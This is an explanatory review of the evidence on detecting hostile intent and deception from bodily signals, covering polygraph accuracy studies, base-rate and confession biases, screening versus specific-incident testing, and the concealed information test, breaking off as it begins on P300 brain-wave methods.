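# Detecting hostile intent from physiological and behavioural signals: the track record and what it implies for AI threat screening

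## What intent screening claims to detect and how the claim is tested

Intent screening means examining large numbers of people, none of them under particular suspicion, for bodily or behavioural signs that one of them plans to do harm. It grew out of lie detection. Early in the twentieth century, psychologists found that blood pressure rose when people lied. This finding led to routine use of the polygraph, which records breathing, heart rate, blood pressure and skin conductance during questioning. Governments have since trained airport officers to watch passengers for signs of stress and paid for sensors that measure bodily signals from a distance. Companies now sell machine-learning systems for the same purpose. *The Chinese AI police tech aimed at physical, psychological and emotional states* (Zhang, 2026) describes an exhibition in Beijing where equipment firms said their cameras could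 measure suspects' vital signs and even their "core motivation". An Israeli firm was offering an automated AI interview to screen flight crews in October 2026, according to The Yeshiva World's *COCKPIT SECURITY*.

A traveller's heart may be racing at an airport checkpoint because she has a bomb in her bag. She may also be afraid of flying, have run from the car park because she is late, or have learned from experience to fear officers in uniform. Even if a sensor measures her pulse perfectly, the reason it is fast has to be inferred. The US Department of Homeland Security's *Privacy Impact Assessment for the Experimental Testing of Project Hostile Intent Technology* (2008) describes a plan to have a computer pick out signs of deception from silent video of airport passengers. It acknowledges that being too hot or running late for a flight could produce similar signs.

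### Arousal, emotion, deception and intent

People who discuss these systems often fail to distinguish between the things a racing heart might indicate. The most basic is arousal, the general activation of the body, which fear, effort, anger, excitement and many other things can cause. The National Research Council's *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008), a review by the research arm of the US national academies, concludes that measures of the autonomic nervous system (which controls the heart, sweat glands and other organs) are essentially measures of arousal.

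An emotion is more specific than arousal. Fear and anger can both speed up the heart, but they are about different things and dispose a person to act differently. Researchers dispute whether they also differ reliably in the body. *Context-aware experience sampling reveals the scale of variation in affective experience* uses the term "fingerprints hypothesis" for the view that each emotion has its own diagnostic bodily pattern. The evidence for this view is weak. According to the review in *Psychophysiological Effects of Downregulating Negative Emotions*, skin conductance and pupil size mostly follow arousal, heart rate depends more on whether a feeling is pleasant or unpleasant, and a meta-analysis by Siegel and colleagues failed to confirm a distinct pattern for each emotion.

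Deception is an attempt to make someone believe something the speaker thinks is false, and people can deceive in almost any emotional state. A person can have concealed knowledge without guilt or lying, for example by seeing a burglary and keeping quiet about it.

Hostile intent, which US Homeland Security documents call "malintent", is a present plan or resolve to cause harm. A person can have it without deceiving anyone if nobody has asked about it. Intent also differs from dangerous conduct, because people sometimes abandon their plans. Conduct can also be dangerous without hostile intent, as when a courier carries a suitcase onto an aircraft without knowing that someone has sewn something dangerous into the lining.

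These distinctions would matter little if the things they separate nearly always occurred together. There are good reasons to think they often do not.

Calm attackers are hard for any screener to detect. In *Affective and predatory violence*, the forensic psychologist Meloy (2025) distinguishes affective from predatory violence. Affective violence is a reaction to a perceived threat, preceded by flushed skin, tense muscles, fast shallow breathing, sweat and dilated pupils. Predatory violence is planned and purposeful, with minimal arousal and no bodily signs that an observer can see. Witnesses over two decades have described targeted attackers as calm, deliberate and methodical. FBI research that Meloy cites found that 62 percent of a sample of active shooters had spent between one month and two years planning.

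This evidence relies on animal studies, attackers' later accounts and witnesses' memories, none of which provides a measurement of an attacker's pulse on the way to the attack. It also concerns the violence itself more than the approach to it. A man carrying a weapon past guards may well fear them, even if he feels nothing about the killing, and Meloy acknowledges that anxiety and ambivalence can accompany a predatory plan. The evidence therefore supports the claim that screeners cannot count on attackers being agitated, but not the stronger claim that attackers are calm.

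Frightened innocent people are much more common. A mild version of the problem is white-coat hypertension, a rise in blood pressure caused by the medical examination itself. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) cites evidence that truthful people may show the responses examiners expect of liars if they belong to a stigmatised group or if others believe they are guilty. If this also happens at checkpoints, an officer's suspicion can help cause the signs that seem to confirm it.

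Even a perfect lie detector would flag people who lie about things of no interest to airport security. The National Research Council's 2008 review gives the example of a traveller who lies about his itinerary to hide an extramarital affair. The size of a bodily response also does not show how much a lie matters. An innocent witness who truthfully recalls a violent crime may react more strongly than someone telling a trivial lie.

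### The argument in five premises

For a flag on a screen to count as evidence of hostile intent, all of the following has to hold, at least roughly:

1. Hostile intent produces a distinctive inner state at the moment of screening.
2. That state produces a bodily or behavioural sign.
3. Other causes seldom produce the same sign.
4. An observer or instrument reads the sign consistently in the field.
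5. The resulting flag is accurate enough for the decision based on it.

The list adapts a chain that the National Research Council set out for the polygraph. That chain runs from deception to a psychological state, a physiological response, a score and the interpretation of that score. Intent screening starts from a plan instead of a lie, which makes the first link less direct. A person tells a lie at a particular moment, in answer to a particular question, but may have made a plan months earlier and not be thinking about it during screening.

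Premises 1 to 4 would matter little if a scanner were shown to pick out attackers in practice, just as physicians used effective drugs long before anyone could explain them. The National Research Council's polygraph report accepts that a set of measures could prove accurate enough to be useful in certain settings despite weak theory. But it also notes that spies and terrorists have not undergone systematic testing and cannot easily be made to, which makes such accuracy hard to prove. Developers therefore test on other people, usually volunteers acting a part, and need premises 1 to 3 as a reason to think that the results carry over to real attackers. The report makes a comparison with baggage X-rays. Engineers understand how different materials appear in an X-ray image, so they can have some confidence that the machine will reveal an object hidden in a way that no trial has covered. Nobody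 has a comparable account of how planning to blow up an aircraft affects skin temperature.

Defenders can answer the objection about the calm attacker by saying that the relevant inner state is fear of discovery, which even a cold-blooded killer may feel in front of a guard. That is plausible and preserves premise 1, but it weakens premise 3, because drug smugglers, people with irregular papers and the man with the affair all fear discovery too.

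A second reply, which concerns premise 3 directly, is that an officer can compare passengers in the same line and look for one who fidgets or reddens far more than the others. This accounts for causes that affect the whole queue, such as a hot terminal, but not for those that affect one person at a time, such as a phobia, a bad back or a late taxi. Developers have sometimes promised more. Privacy SOS quotes a September 2008 Press Association report that the Homeland Security "Malintent system" could tell a "rushed, stressed and sweaty passenger" from a terrorist, which is premise 3 stated as a design goal.

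The most practical reply is to lower the standard in premise 5. In the plan for Project Hostile Intent, the computer would silently alert the officer, who would then ask more questions to find out whether deception or something in the surroundings caused the behaviour. A flag that leads only to more questions can acceptably be wrong far more often than one that leads to an arrest, but it must still do better than picking passengers at random. The officer would then have to tell the terrorist from the late traveller by interviewing them, and evidence is needed that this works too.

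### Screening and specific-incident testing

Much of the favourable evidence about reading the body comes from a different task, the specific-incident test, in which the examiner knows that something happened and wants to know whether this person was involved. The National Research Council's polygraph report gives the example "Did you plant the bomb that exploded at location X on June 12?" The question has one true answer, and a guilty person knows exactly what it refers to. Investigators have usually also narrowed the list of suspects, so a fair share of the people they test may be guilty.

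In screening there is no known event to ask about, so the questions are generic, such as "Have you released classified information to any unauthorized person?" Two employees may each have carried a report down the corridor without its proper wrapping. One remembers this on hearing the question, while the other thinks nothing of it. If both answer "no", it is hard to say whether either is lying, and harder to say what their skin conductance should show.

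Screening job applicants is harder still, because the employer wants to know about future conduct. The examiner can ask only about past acts, such as drug use, and must then assume that someone who lies about them is at risk of doing something different later, such as spying. Checkpoint screening is also concerned with future conduct, and often has even less evidence to use, since people filmed in a queue are not asked any questions. In an intermediate case, investigators suspect a group of people of ties to a known terrorist organisation and can ask about its leaders and meeting places, details that an outsider would not recognise.

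Almost all the research the council found on polygraph validity concerned specific incidents, and the council judged that generalising from those studies to screening "is not justified". The same caution applies to any newer device whose makers tested it by asking volunteers about a mock crime.

### Scoring a test

Suppose researchers secretly give ten of 100 volunteers a dummy bomb each, then send all 100 through a mock checkpoint, where a scanner flags 26 of them. This hypothetical example is enough to define the measures that matter.

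| | Carrying the dummy bomb | Carrying nothing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | 18 | 26 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 72 | 74 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the test flags, here 8 of 10, or 80 percent. The false positive rate is the share of innocent cases that it flags, here 18 of 90, or 20 percent. Calm attackers lower sensitivity and frightened innocent people raise the false positive rate, so premises 1 and 2 are largely about sensitivity, and premise 3 is about the false positive rate.

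The base rate is the share of true cases among everyone tested, here 10 percent. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who are true cases, here 8 of 26, or about 31 percent. An officer looking at a flagged passenger needs the positive predictive value, which is easy to confuse with sensitivity. The scanner's sensitivity is 80 percent because it flags that share of the bomb carriers, but more than two thirds of the people it flags have no bomb.

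The likelihood ratio is sensitivity divided by the false positive rate, and it is the factor by which a flag multiplies the odds. Here it is 80/20, or 4. Before the scan, the odds that a given volunteer had the dummy bomb were 1 to 9. After a flag they are 4 to 9, the same as the 8 to 18 in the table. A flag from this scanner is evidence, but the odds after a flag also depend on the odds before it. At real checkpoints the starting odds are so low that nearly every flag falls on an innocent person.

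A vendor could truthfully advertise the scanner as "80 percent accurate", since it classifies 80 of the 100 volunteers correctly. An officer who flagged nobody would be 90 percent accurate. If 50 of the 100 had carried dummy bombs, the scanner would still be 80 percent accurate, but 80 percent of its flags would be correct instead of 31 percent. A single accuracy figure doesn't show the base rate, and it counts a missed attacker and a wrongly flagged traveller as equal errors.

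Accuracy also depends on the threshold. Most instruments produce a score, and a person has to decide how high it must be to trigger a flag. The National Research Council calculated the accuracy of a hypothetical lie detector of fixed quality at three thresholds, set to catch 80, 50 and 20 percent of liars. When half the people tested were lying, it classified 82, 73 and 60 percent of people correctly. When one in a thousand was lying, it classified 84, 97 and 99.5 percent correctly, and the threshold with the highest accuracy was the one that missed 80 percent of the liars.

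To compare tests without fixing a threshold, researchers use the accuracy index. They plot sensitivity against the false positive rate at every possible threshold and take the area under the curve. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. The index equals the probability that a randomly chosen true case scores higher than a randomly chosen innocent one. In the council's illustration, a test with an index of 0.8 can catch half the liars while wrongly flagging 12 percent of truthful people, or catch 88 percent of the liars while wrongly flagging half of truthful people. The likelihood ratio is about 4 at the first setting and below 2 at the second. Which setting to use is a policy choice, because it depends on how bad each kind of mistake is.

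An examiner can also make a test look more accurate than it is by declaring the hard cases inconclusive and leaving them out of the count. Across nine sets of results from screening studies at the US Defense Department's polygraph institute, the share of cases without a verdict ranged from zero to 50 percent.

All of these measures depend on the scanner giving the same person the same result each time, and on the researchers knowing who was really carrying what. Reliability, the subject of premise 4, is the consistency of a test's results. Validity is the degree to which a test measures what its users say it measures. A test can be reliable without being valid. The Department of Homeland Security's *Centralized Hostile Intent Privacy Impact Assessment* describes filming trained actors and members of the travelling public for a project on spotting behavioural indicators over remote video.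 If several officers see the same indicator in an actor's performance, their agreement is evidence of reliability, but it cannot show that the indicator is related to hostile intent, since the actor has none.

Reliability can't be assumed, because experienced interpreters can read the same charts differently. In a 1981 study by Szucko and Kleinmuntz, which the council's polygraph report describes, six experienced interpreters rated the same 30 polygraph charts on an eight-step scale of confidence in guilt. If the same step had been the cutoff for all six, the most conservative interpreter would have falsely accused 27 percent of the innocent people and the most liberal 76 percent.

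Ground truth is knowledge, independent of the test, of who really lied or planned harm. Researchers have it at a mock checkpoint because they handed out the dummy bombs, but the people carrying them intend no real harm. At a real checkpoint the intent might be real, but ground truth is usually missing, since a passenger who flies without incident may have had no plan or may have dropped one. Evaluators therefore use a proxy outcome, which they can count in place of hostile intent. Project Hostile Intent was to compare the computer's output with manual analysis of the same behaviour and with the outcome of the officer's interview, but neither shows who planned an attack. Arrests are another common proxy. Screening a crowd will turn up some people who have committed other crimes, whom the National Research Council's 2008 review calls "true positives of another sort". It is debatable whether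 they should count in a programme's favour, but they do not show that it can find terrorists.

The polygraph programme at the US Department of Energy's weapons laboratories shows how much a test's apparent success can depend on what counts as a correct detection. Among the first 2,000 employees tested, 85 showed a "significant response" that required further testing. Examiners cleared all 85 after they admitted to minor infractions, such as pillow talk. Agency officials said repeatedly that the programme was looking for serious breaches. By that standard, and assuming that nobody was hiding anything worse, all 85 were false positives, but some of the programme's representatives counted them as successes. The council also heard many times that almost everyone who has held a security clearance has committed some minor infraction. If so, equally determined interrogation of employees who had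 passed the test might have produced similar confessions, but nobody had tried it.

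## Inferring deception from bodily arousal: the polygraph

Polygraph examiners infer lies from bodily reactions, which they believe are stronger when people lie than when they tell the truth. A single strong reaction means little, because people differ in how strongly their bodies react. The examiner therefore compares one person's reactions to different questions, so the choice of questions matters as much as the sensors.

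In the oldest method, the relevant-irrelevant test, the examiner compares reactions to a question like "Did you rob the bank on Friday?" with reactions to a neutral one like "Is today Monday?" An accusation of bank robbery can alarm anyone, so an innocent person may easily fail. The comparison question test is meant to deal with this problem. *A comprehensive meta-analysis of the comparison question polygraph test* (Honts, Thurber and Handler, 2021) describes it as now the most commonly used polygraph test in the world.

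### How a comparison question test works

Suppose the police suspect a man of burglary. The examiner first interviews him about the case, his medical history and the questions to come. The National Research Council says this interview may last from 30 minutes to more than two hours. The examiner also tries to convince him that the machine works. For example, the man may pick a playing card and then deny having picked each card in turn while the instrument records him, so that the examiner can show him which denial was false. In some of these demonstrations, the examiner tricks the examinee. The examiner wants the man to trust the machine because he should then dread the questions about the burglary only if he committed it.

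In a burglary case, the relevant questions are about the burglary, such as "Did you break into the house?" The comparison questions are about wrongdoing in general, such as "Have you ever stolen anything?" In the probable-lie version of the test, the examiner gives instructions that push an innocent person towards answering "no", although most people have stolen something. In the directed-lie version, the examiner openly tells the suspect to give a false answer, for example by denying that he ever lied before the age of 20. Directed lies are easier to standardise because the examiner does not have to find a question that will make each person lie.

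The examiner then goes through the list of questions several times while the instrument records. To score the chart, the examiner compares the reaction to each relevant question with the reaction to a comparison question, scoring each bodily measure separately on a seven-point scale. By convention the scale runs from -3, for a much stronger reaction to the relevant question, to +3, for a much stronger reaction to the comparison question. Three relevant questions, three measures and three runs produce 27 scores, which the examiner adds up. A clearly negative total counts as deceptive, a clearly positive one as truthful, and one near zero as inconclusive.

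The advantage of this design over watching passengers in a queue is that a person's general nervousness should largely cancel out. A man whose heart races whenever he is in a police station will have a racing heart during both sorts of question. The test requires only that liars react more to the relevant questions than to the comparison questions, and that truthful people do the opposite. Liars need not be more agitated overall than truthful people.

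### When innocent people fear the accusation

The weak point is the assumption about truthful people. It implies that an innocent man taking a polygraph test in a burglary investigation worries more about whether he once stole something minor than about being charged with burglary.

| Examinee | "Did you break into the house?" | "Have you ever stolen anything?" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burglar | Lies, strong reaction | Lies, weaker reaction | Deceptive |
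| Innocent, trusts the test | Truthful, weak reaction | Lies or is unsure, stronger reaction | Truthful |
| Innocent, fears a false accusation | Truthful, strong reaction | Lies or is unsure, weaker reaction | Deceptive |

The burglar and the frightened innocent man produce the same pattern. Comparison questions control for fear that lasts throughout the test, but not for fear of one particular question. The National Research Council gives the example of a weapons scientist asked "Have you committed espionage?" and "Have you ever taken something that did not belong to you?" A loyal scientist might understandably react more to the first. People who have been wrongly accused before may have the same problem.

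The theories behind the polygraph test give little support to premise 3, that other causes seldom produce the same sign. One theory is that the habit of telling the truth conflicts with the motive to deceive. Another is that a question about a crime brings back the emotion of committing it, and a third is that liars react because they fear punishment. The council found that all three also predict strong reactions from some truthful people. It also found no mock-crime study with independent evidence that relevant questions stimulated liars more than comparison questions did, or that comparison questions stimulated truthful people at least as much as relevant ones did.

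None of this shows how often innocent people fail. The direct evidence on stigma, one suspected cause of such failures, conflicts. Records of 1,141 examinations in training classes at the US Defense Department's polygraph institute showed significantly more false positives among 81 truthful African American examinees than among 320 truthful white ones. A study of 375 tests by trainees at the same institute found no reliable difference in accuracy by race. The National Research Council describes both but could find no research report on the 1,141 examinations.

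The opposite worry is that people who feel little fear or guilt will pass even when they lie. Two studies in the council's review compared psychopathic and non-psychopathic prison inmates, and neither found any difference in how well the test detected their lies. These results count against the idea that a cold personality is enough to defeat the test, but the studies were small and concerned specific incidents, so they do not settle what would happen with a calm attacker.

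### What the accuracy studies found

The best-known attempt to measure the polygraph's accuracy is the National Research Council's 2003 review. Its staff found reports of 194 studies. To be considered, a study had to describe its procedure well enough for others to repeat it, establish the truth independently of the polygraph, include both guilty and innocent people, and use scorers who did not know which were which. The council used 57 of the studies, about 30 percent, to estimate accuracy.

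Even these studies were mostly weak. The reviewers rated each one from 1 (best) to 5 on the soundness of its design and on its relevance to real testing. Only 18 percent of the 57 averaged 2 or better on design, and only 9 percent on relevance. Agencies that rely on the polygraph funded most of the research, and two federal agencies did not hand over unclassified reports the reviewers requested. However, a crude comparison by funding source did not show that studies with ties to these agencies got better results.

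Fifty of the 57 studies took place in laboratories, typically with students, military trainees or other volunteers, some of whom committed a mock crime and then lied about it. They yielded 52 sets of results from 3,099 examinations. The median accuracy index was 0.86, and the middle half of the results fell between 0.81 and 0.91. If the scores of liars and truthful people follow bell curves of equal width, an index of 0.86 means an examiner can catch about 78 percent of liars while failing about 22 percent of truthful people. At those rates, the odds that a person is lying are about 3.5 times as high after a failed test as before it.

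Accuracy varied widely around the median. Among studies with a false positive rate of roughly 10 percent, sensitivity ranged from 43 to 100 percent. Small samples explain some of this variation, since half the sets of results came from 48 people or fewer, but the National Research Council judged that chance did not explain all of it. The reviewers looked for other explanations, such as test format and study quality, with little success. Accuracy had also not improved over the decades. An agency choosing a polygraph test therefore cannot assume that its own programme's accuracy will be near the median.

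Only seven field studies, with 582 tests in all, were good enough to include. Their accuracy indexes ran from 0.711 to 0.999, with a median of 0.89. Laboratory studies gave similar results, but the council concluded that both sets of figures were probably too high, for different reasons.

Laboratory studies test the polygraph under unusually favourable conditions. Each volunteer knows whether he took the money, the test comes soon afterwards, and a well-trained examiner uses well-maintained equipment. Real suspects are more varied, their cases are messier, and months may have passed. Researchers likewise first try new medical tests on patients who clearly have the disease and people who clearly don't, and the tests seldom perform as well once ordinary clinics use them on a wider range of patients.

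In the field, the examiner usually knows something about the evidence. An examiner who already believes a suspect is guilty may unintentionally ask the relevant questions in a way that produces a stronger reaction. The chart then reflects the detective's evidence as well as the suspect's lie, so some of the accuracy credited to the test comes from the evidence. Having a second examiner score the chart blind does not solve this, because the questioning has already affected the recording.

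### How confessions inflate accuracy

Field researchers also need to know who was really guilty, and they often rely on confessions. This is a problem because the test result can affect who confesses. Police press harder on suspects who fail, and those suspects may think there is no point in holding out.

The National Research Council illustrates the effect with a hypothetical city where 300 guilty suspects take the test and two thirds fail. Of those who fail, 30 percent confess, compared with 10 percent of those who pass, and nobody establishes the truth about those who don't confess.

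| | Failed the test | Passed the test | Apparent sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All guilty suspects | 200 | 100 | 67 percent |
| Guilty suspects who confessed | 60 | 10 | 86 percent |

A researcher who studies only the 70 confirmed cases will find that the polygraph detected 86 percent of the guilty, although the true figure is 67 percent. A worthless test can look useful for the same reason. If the test were a coin toss, 150 of the guilty suspects would fail and 150 would pass. At the same confession rates, 45 of those who failed and 15 of those who passed would confess, so the coin's sensitivity would appear to be 75 percent. If guilty suspects confessed only after failing, it would appear to be 100 percent.

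False positives can disappear from the count in a similar way. When an innocent suspect fails the test, the police may focus on him and stop looking for anyone else. He does not confess and the real culprit is never pressed to, so the case stays unsolved and never enters a study of solved cases. An innocent suspect who passes is more likely to enter the study, because the police keep looking and may get a confession from someone else.

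These examples show that the bias can be large, but they don't establish its size in any actual study. Measuring it would take a field experiment in which researchers establish the truth for everyone tested, whatever their test result. In one possible design described by the council, examiners would test some people normally and others with a recording secretly fed in from a person in the next room. Investigators would later determine who had lied without using the polygraph results. The council found no field experiments of any kind on the polygraph's validity.

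The National Research Council concluded that polygraph tests can tell lying from truth-telling at rates "well above chance, though well below perfection". This conclusion applies only to specific-incident tests of people who are similar to those in the research and have no training in countermeasures, which are deliberate efforts to distort the result. The council also concluded that countermeasures could reduce the test's accuracy, particularly when used by spies and others with strong motives and ample resources.

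### The case for higher accuracy

Polygraph researchers have produced two large reviews since then. The first, *Meta-Analytic Survey of Criterion Accuracy of Validated Polygraph Techniques* (Gougler, Nelson and colleagues, 2011), came from a committee of the American Polygraph Association, the largest professional body for examiners. It pooled 38 studies covering 3,723 examinations and found that examiners were right in 89 percent of decisions on tests about a single issue, 85 percent on tests about several issues and 87 percent overall.

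These figures are percentages of correct decisions, not accuracy indexes, so they are not directly comparable with the council's 0.86. They also exclude inconclusive results, about 13 percent of the total. If inconclusive results count as failures to reach a correct verdict, the overall figure falls to about 76 percent.

The committee was fairly frank about the weaknesses of its material. It excluded two techniques with reported accuracy above 99 percent from its averages, partly because their developers had run the studies and taken part in them. One study of 12 people had reported perfect accuracy after dropping one of its six truthful participants, who had made a false confession. Another study relied only on confessions to establish the truth and reported near-perfect accuracy. Gougler and colleagues noted that this result was to be expected given the selection problem. They accepted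 that field studies in general may overestimate accuracy somewhat.

The 2021 review by Honts and colleagues is a more serious challenge to the council because it addresses the objection that laboratory results do not carry over to real cases. They collected 138 sets of results, 59 of which had appeared too late for the council to use. They measured accuracy as a correlation between the truth and the verdict, in which inconclusive results lowered the correlation less than errors did. The average was 0.69, which they converted to an accuracy index of 0.91.

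That is higher than 0.86, but the practical difference is modest. On the same assumption about bell curves, an index of 0.91 would let an examiner catch about 83 percent of liars while failing 17 percent of truthful people, compared with 78 and 22 percent at 0.86. The two sides disagree much more about how well the test works outside the laboratory.

Critics have long argued that a mock crime is more like a game than an interrogation, since volunteers have little reason to feel fear or guilt. Honts and colleagues reply that real stakes seem to make the test more accurate, which would mean that laboratory studies underestimate the polygraph. The average correlation was 0.61 in studies that gave people no incentive to pass, 0.65 in those that offered an incentive such as a reward, and 0.76 in those with real-world consequences.

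The studies with real-world consequences were essentially the field studies, which usually relied on confessions to establish who had lied. Higher stakes and selective confessions would both make field results look better than laboratory results, so we cannot tell from the gap which is responsible. Experiments alone provide a fairer test of the effect of stakes because researchers know who lied. In these, the correlation was 0.61 without an incentive and 0.66 with one, a difference that was not statistically significant. This is compatible with a small benefit from motivation, but it gives little reason to think that a suspect facing prison is easier to read than a volunteer. Laboratory incentives are also too weak to rule out the possibility that real stakes frighten innocent people into failing.

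The best evidence against this objection comes from two field studies that did not depend on confessions in the usual way. They used paired testing, in which examiners test two people who contradict each other about a fact, so at least one of them should be lying. Their correlations were 0.72 and 0.80, no lower than the average for field studies. With only two studies and a disputed method, this is weak evidence that confession bias may not fully explain the field results.

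Iacono and Ben-Shakhar (2019), in *Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique*, reviewed much of the same literature and reached a very different conclusion. They examined the research published since the council's report, including a new method for estimating accuracy, and found little change in the quality of the research. They accept that the test does better than chance, but say that its error rate is still unknown and that proponents have misrepresented the council as endorsing claims of 90 percent accuracy. Honts and colleagues call much of this argument unsupported speculation.

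Iacono and Ben-Shakhar's main point is better supported. An unknown error rate is not necessarily high, and the newer studies do strengthen the case that the test can detect lies about specific incidents. But the field studies still use similar methods, which Honts and colleagues themselves describe as disturbing. Adding more studies with the same possible bias narrows the margin of error around an estimate that may be wrong.

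The polygraph does seem to meet a lower standard. People judging lies without any equipment are right only about 54 percent of the time. The review *Lie Detection*, in the journal *Current Directions in Psychological Science*, acknowledges that physiological methods do better than this, but finds that their detection rates are still well below what a court needs to establish guilt beyond reasonable doubt. A detective might reasonably want the result of such a test when choosing which of three suspects to investigate first, but that is a different problem from a security agency's decision about whom to trust with secrets.

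### Why the results do not carry over to screening

None of the 57 studies tested ordinary screening. Four simulated it by asking general questions after a mock crime, but everyone involved still knew that the experimenters had staged a particular offence. Between a fifth and a half of the participants in a typical polygraph study are guilty, whereas hardly any employees in a security programme are spies. The review by Honts and colleagues excluded broad pre-employment screening tests, so it does not supply the missing evidence.

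Screening also weakens the contrast between relevant and comparison questions, on which the comparison question test depends. In a burglary investigation, the relevant question "Did you break into the house?" is very different from the comparison question "Have you ever stolen anything?" In screening, a relevant question such as "Have you ever had unauthorised foreign contacts?" is a vague question about a person's past, much like a comparison question. The National Research Council thought it plausible that this similarity would make liars harder to identify. For this reason, and because general questions are ambiguous and the truth is difficult to establish, it concluded that accuracy is almost certainly lower in screening than in specific-incident testing.

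The evidence that comes closest to screening is mixed. In a 1989 experiment by Barland, Honts and Barger, examiners failed to identify 66 percent of the guilty participants. A later study of the Test for Espionage and Sabotage, a directed-lie test that the US Department of Energy adopted for its employees, reported a much better accuracy index of 0.90, but the study's design favoured the test. When truthful participants failed, examiners questioned them further to find innocent explanations for their reactions. If they found one, the researchers could drop that person from the study, which made the reported false positive rate too low. Nobody looked for similar reasons to drop the liars whom the test had caught.

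The only results from a real screening programme concern 769 applicants for security jobs at Atlanta's airport between 1995 and 1997. Examiners asked about matters such as criminal convictions, bankruptcies and recent marijuana use. The accuracy index was 0.81, well above chance but in the bottom quarter of the results that the council examined. The study was not good enough to be included among the 57, and it used the older relevant-irrelevant test, which examiners scored by overall impression. Even taken at face value, it shows that examiners could detect lies about the past, but it does not show that they could tell which applicants would be dangerous.

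In several simulations, examiners could tell better than chance that a person was lying about something, but could not reliably tell which answer was the lie. The council compared following up on the question that triggered the suspicion to choosing by coin toss. An employee who has passed secrets to a foreign government might react to a question about sabotage, admit to a small lapse in that area and satisfy the examiner. This makes it harder to be confident about the 85 Energy Department employees who showed significant responses and then admitted to minor infractions, because examiners may have accepted the admissions without finding what caused the responses.

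Defenders of the polygraph can cite later results from Gougler and colleagues, who report that examiners using the directed-lie screening test made correct decisions 84 to 86 percent of the time, depending on the scoring method and excluding inconclusive results. These figures suggest that a polygraph test can be fairly accurate even when its questions are general. But a screening programme needs far higher accuracy to find rare offenders without accusing many innocent people. The National Research Council calculated that, in a workforce of 10,000 that included ten spies, even a test with an accuracy index of 0.90 would wrongly flag about 1,600 loyal employees in order to catch eight of the spies. It concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough to justify relying on it to screen federal employees.

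### Polygraph use by US agencies

In 1988 Congress sharply limited the use of polygraphs in employment, largely because of doubts about screening, but federal security agencies went on testing their own staff and applicants. When the National Research Council reported, most US police departments were also testing applicants, and the Energy Department's programme had expanded from about 1,300 employees to several thousand more. The National Security Agency was screening with the relevant-irrelevant test, which polygraph researchers generally considered outmoded. Agencies also value the polygraph for deterring misconduct and prompting admissions, which it may do even if it cannot detect lies.

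A polygraph test that is accurate in expert hands may be less accurate in practice. Only 26 of the 50 states license examiners, according to Honts and colleagues, who criticise some official practice as strongly as the polygraph's opponents do. They describe a 2016 criminal case in which an FBI supervisor testified that the bureau's policy was to avoid missing liars, with almost no concern for false positives. Examiners treated inconclusive results as signs of deception. Honts calculated that under this policy only 17 percent of innocent people who took an FBI test would avoid interrogation. The other 83 percent would be at risk of confessing falsely, and examiners are no better than other people at telling false confessions from true ones.

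The Pentagon has recently been using the polygraph to look for people who talk to the press. *Pentagon seeks $30.3m for an AI lie detector to vet its staff* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a report in *MIT Technology Review* that the department has used the tests more often under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. In September 2026 *The New York Times* reported that examiners had tested about 50 officers on the Joint Staff, which supports the country's most senior military officers. The Pentagon's security agency has asked for money to develop Polygraph+, a system that would take readings without touching the person.

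The polygraph is in some ways better suited to leak inquiries than to routine vetting, because examiners can ask about a particular disclosure. But testing a whole group gives up much of this advantage, because most of its members are innocent. Suppose that one of 50 officers leaked a document and that the test performs as well as the median laboratory study, catching 78 percent of liars and failing 22 percent of truthful people. About 11 innocent officers would fail, and the leaker would have a 22 percent chance of passing.

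## Detecting concealed knowledge and lies about planned acts

An examiner could test whether the 50 officers recognise a detail that only the leaker would know, instead of asking them whether they leaked the document. Suppose investigators know that the leaker gave the document to a reporter in a hotel car park, and have kept this secret. The examiner asks each officer where the handover took place and reads out five possible answers: a museum, a railway station, a hotel car park, a church and a bookshop. Only the leaker has a reason to react more strongly to the car park than to the other places.

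Psychologists call this a concealed information test, or guilty knowledge test. Ben-Shakhar (2012), in *Current Research and Potential Applications of the Concealed Information Test*, attributes the reaction mainly to the orienting response, a shift of attention towards something significant. Skin conductance rises, breathing becomes weaker and the heart briefly slows. This can happen without a lie, so an officer who walked past during the handover would also react to the car park, even if he told the examiner what he had seen. The test detects recognition, so investigators still have to find out how the person came to know.

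An innocent officer may fear the whole test, but he has no reason to fear the car park more than the museum. The wrong answers are therefore much better controls than the comparison question test's questions about past wrongdoing.

### The chance that an innocent person fails

If the five places are equally plausible, an innocent officer has a 1 in 5 chance of reacting most strongly to the right one. The examiner can add questions about other details, such as the day, the reporter's first name and the colour of the envelope. If the reactions to different questions are independent, the chance that an innocent officer reacts most strongly to the right detail on all *n* questions is (1/5)ⁿ. The chance is higher if the rule allows one miss.

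| Number of questions | Innocent person hits on every question | Innocent person hits on all, or all but one |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 percent | 36 percent |
| 4 | 0.16 percent | 2.7 percent |
| 6 | 0.006 percent | 0.16 percent |

If three hits on four questions count as a fail, about one of the 49 innocent officers would fail, compared with about 11 on the polygraph test. Requiring four hits would probably clear all of them, but it would also make the leaker harder to catch. If he has a 75 percent chance of reacting most to the right detail on each question, his chance of failing would drop from 74 percent to 32 percent. Researchers often average the sizes of the reactions instead of counting hits, but the same trade-off applies. According to *What's on your mind?* (2014), the test can be used in fewer cases than lie detectors, but examiners can set the risk of a false accusation very low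 beforehand.

The calculation fails if innocent people learn the details of the crime. Ben-Shakhar describes two experiments in which such people were indistinguishable from guilty ones when tested straight after the mock crime. Guilty people can also beat the test by recalling an exciting memory whenever they hear a wrong answer, and they forget some details. One or two weeks after a mock crime, participants often no longer reacted to incidental details such as a picture on the wall, though they still reacted to central ones such as the weapon.

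When Ben-Shakhar wrote, only two studies had measured the concealed information test's accuracy in real criminal cases, both with the Israeli police. The test had a false positive rate of 2 percent and missed 42 percent of the guilty in one study, and the rates were 5 and 20 percent in the other. Examiners had asked only around two questions per case, immediately after a comparison question test, which may have dulled the suspects' reactions. Japanese police use the concealed information test routinely, about 5,000 times a year, typically with five questions. It is rare elsewhere, partly because investigators seldom have enough secret details. By one estimate, the FBI could have used it in only 13 percent of its polygraph cases.

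### A mock terrorist plot

The test also works with a brain wave called the P300, a rise in voltage that scalp electrodes pick up roughly 300 to 800 milliseconds after a person sees something rare and meaningful. The examiner flashes the true detail and several false ones on a screen, each many times, and a computer averages the responses to each.

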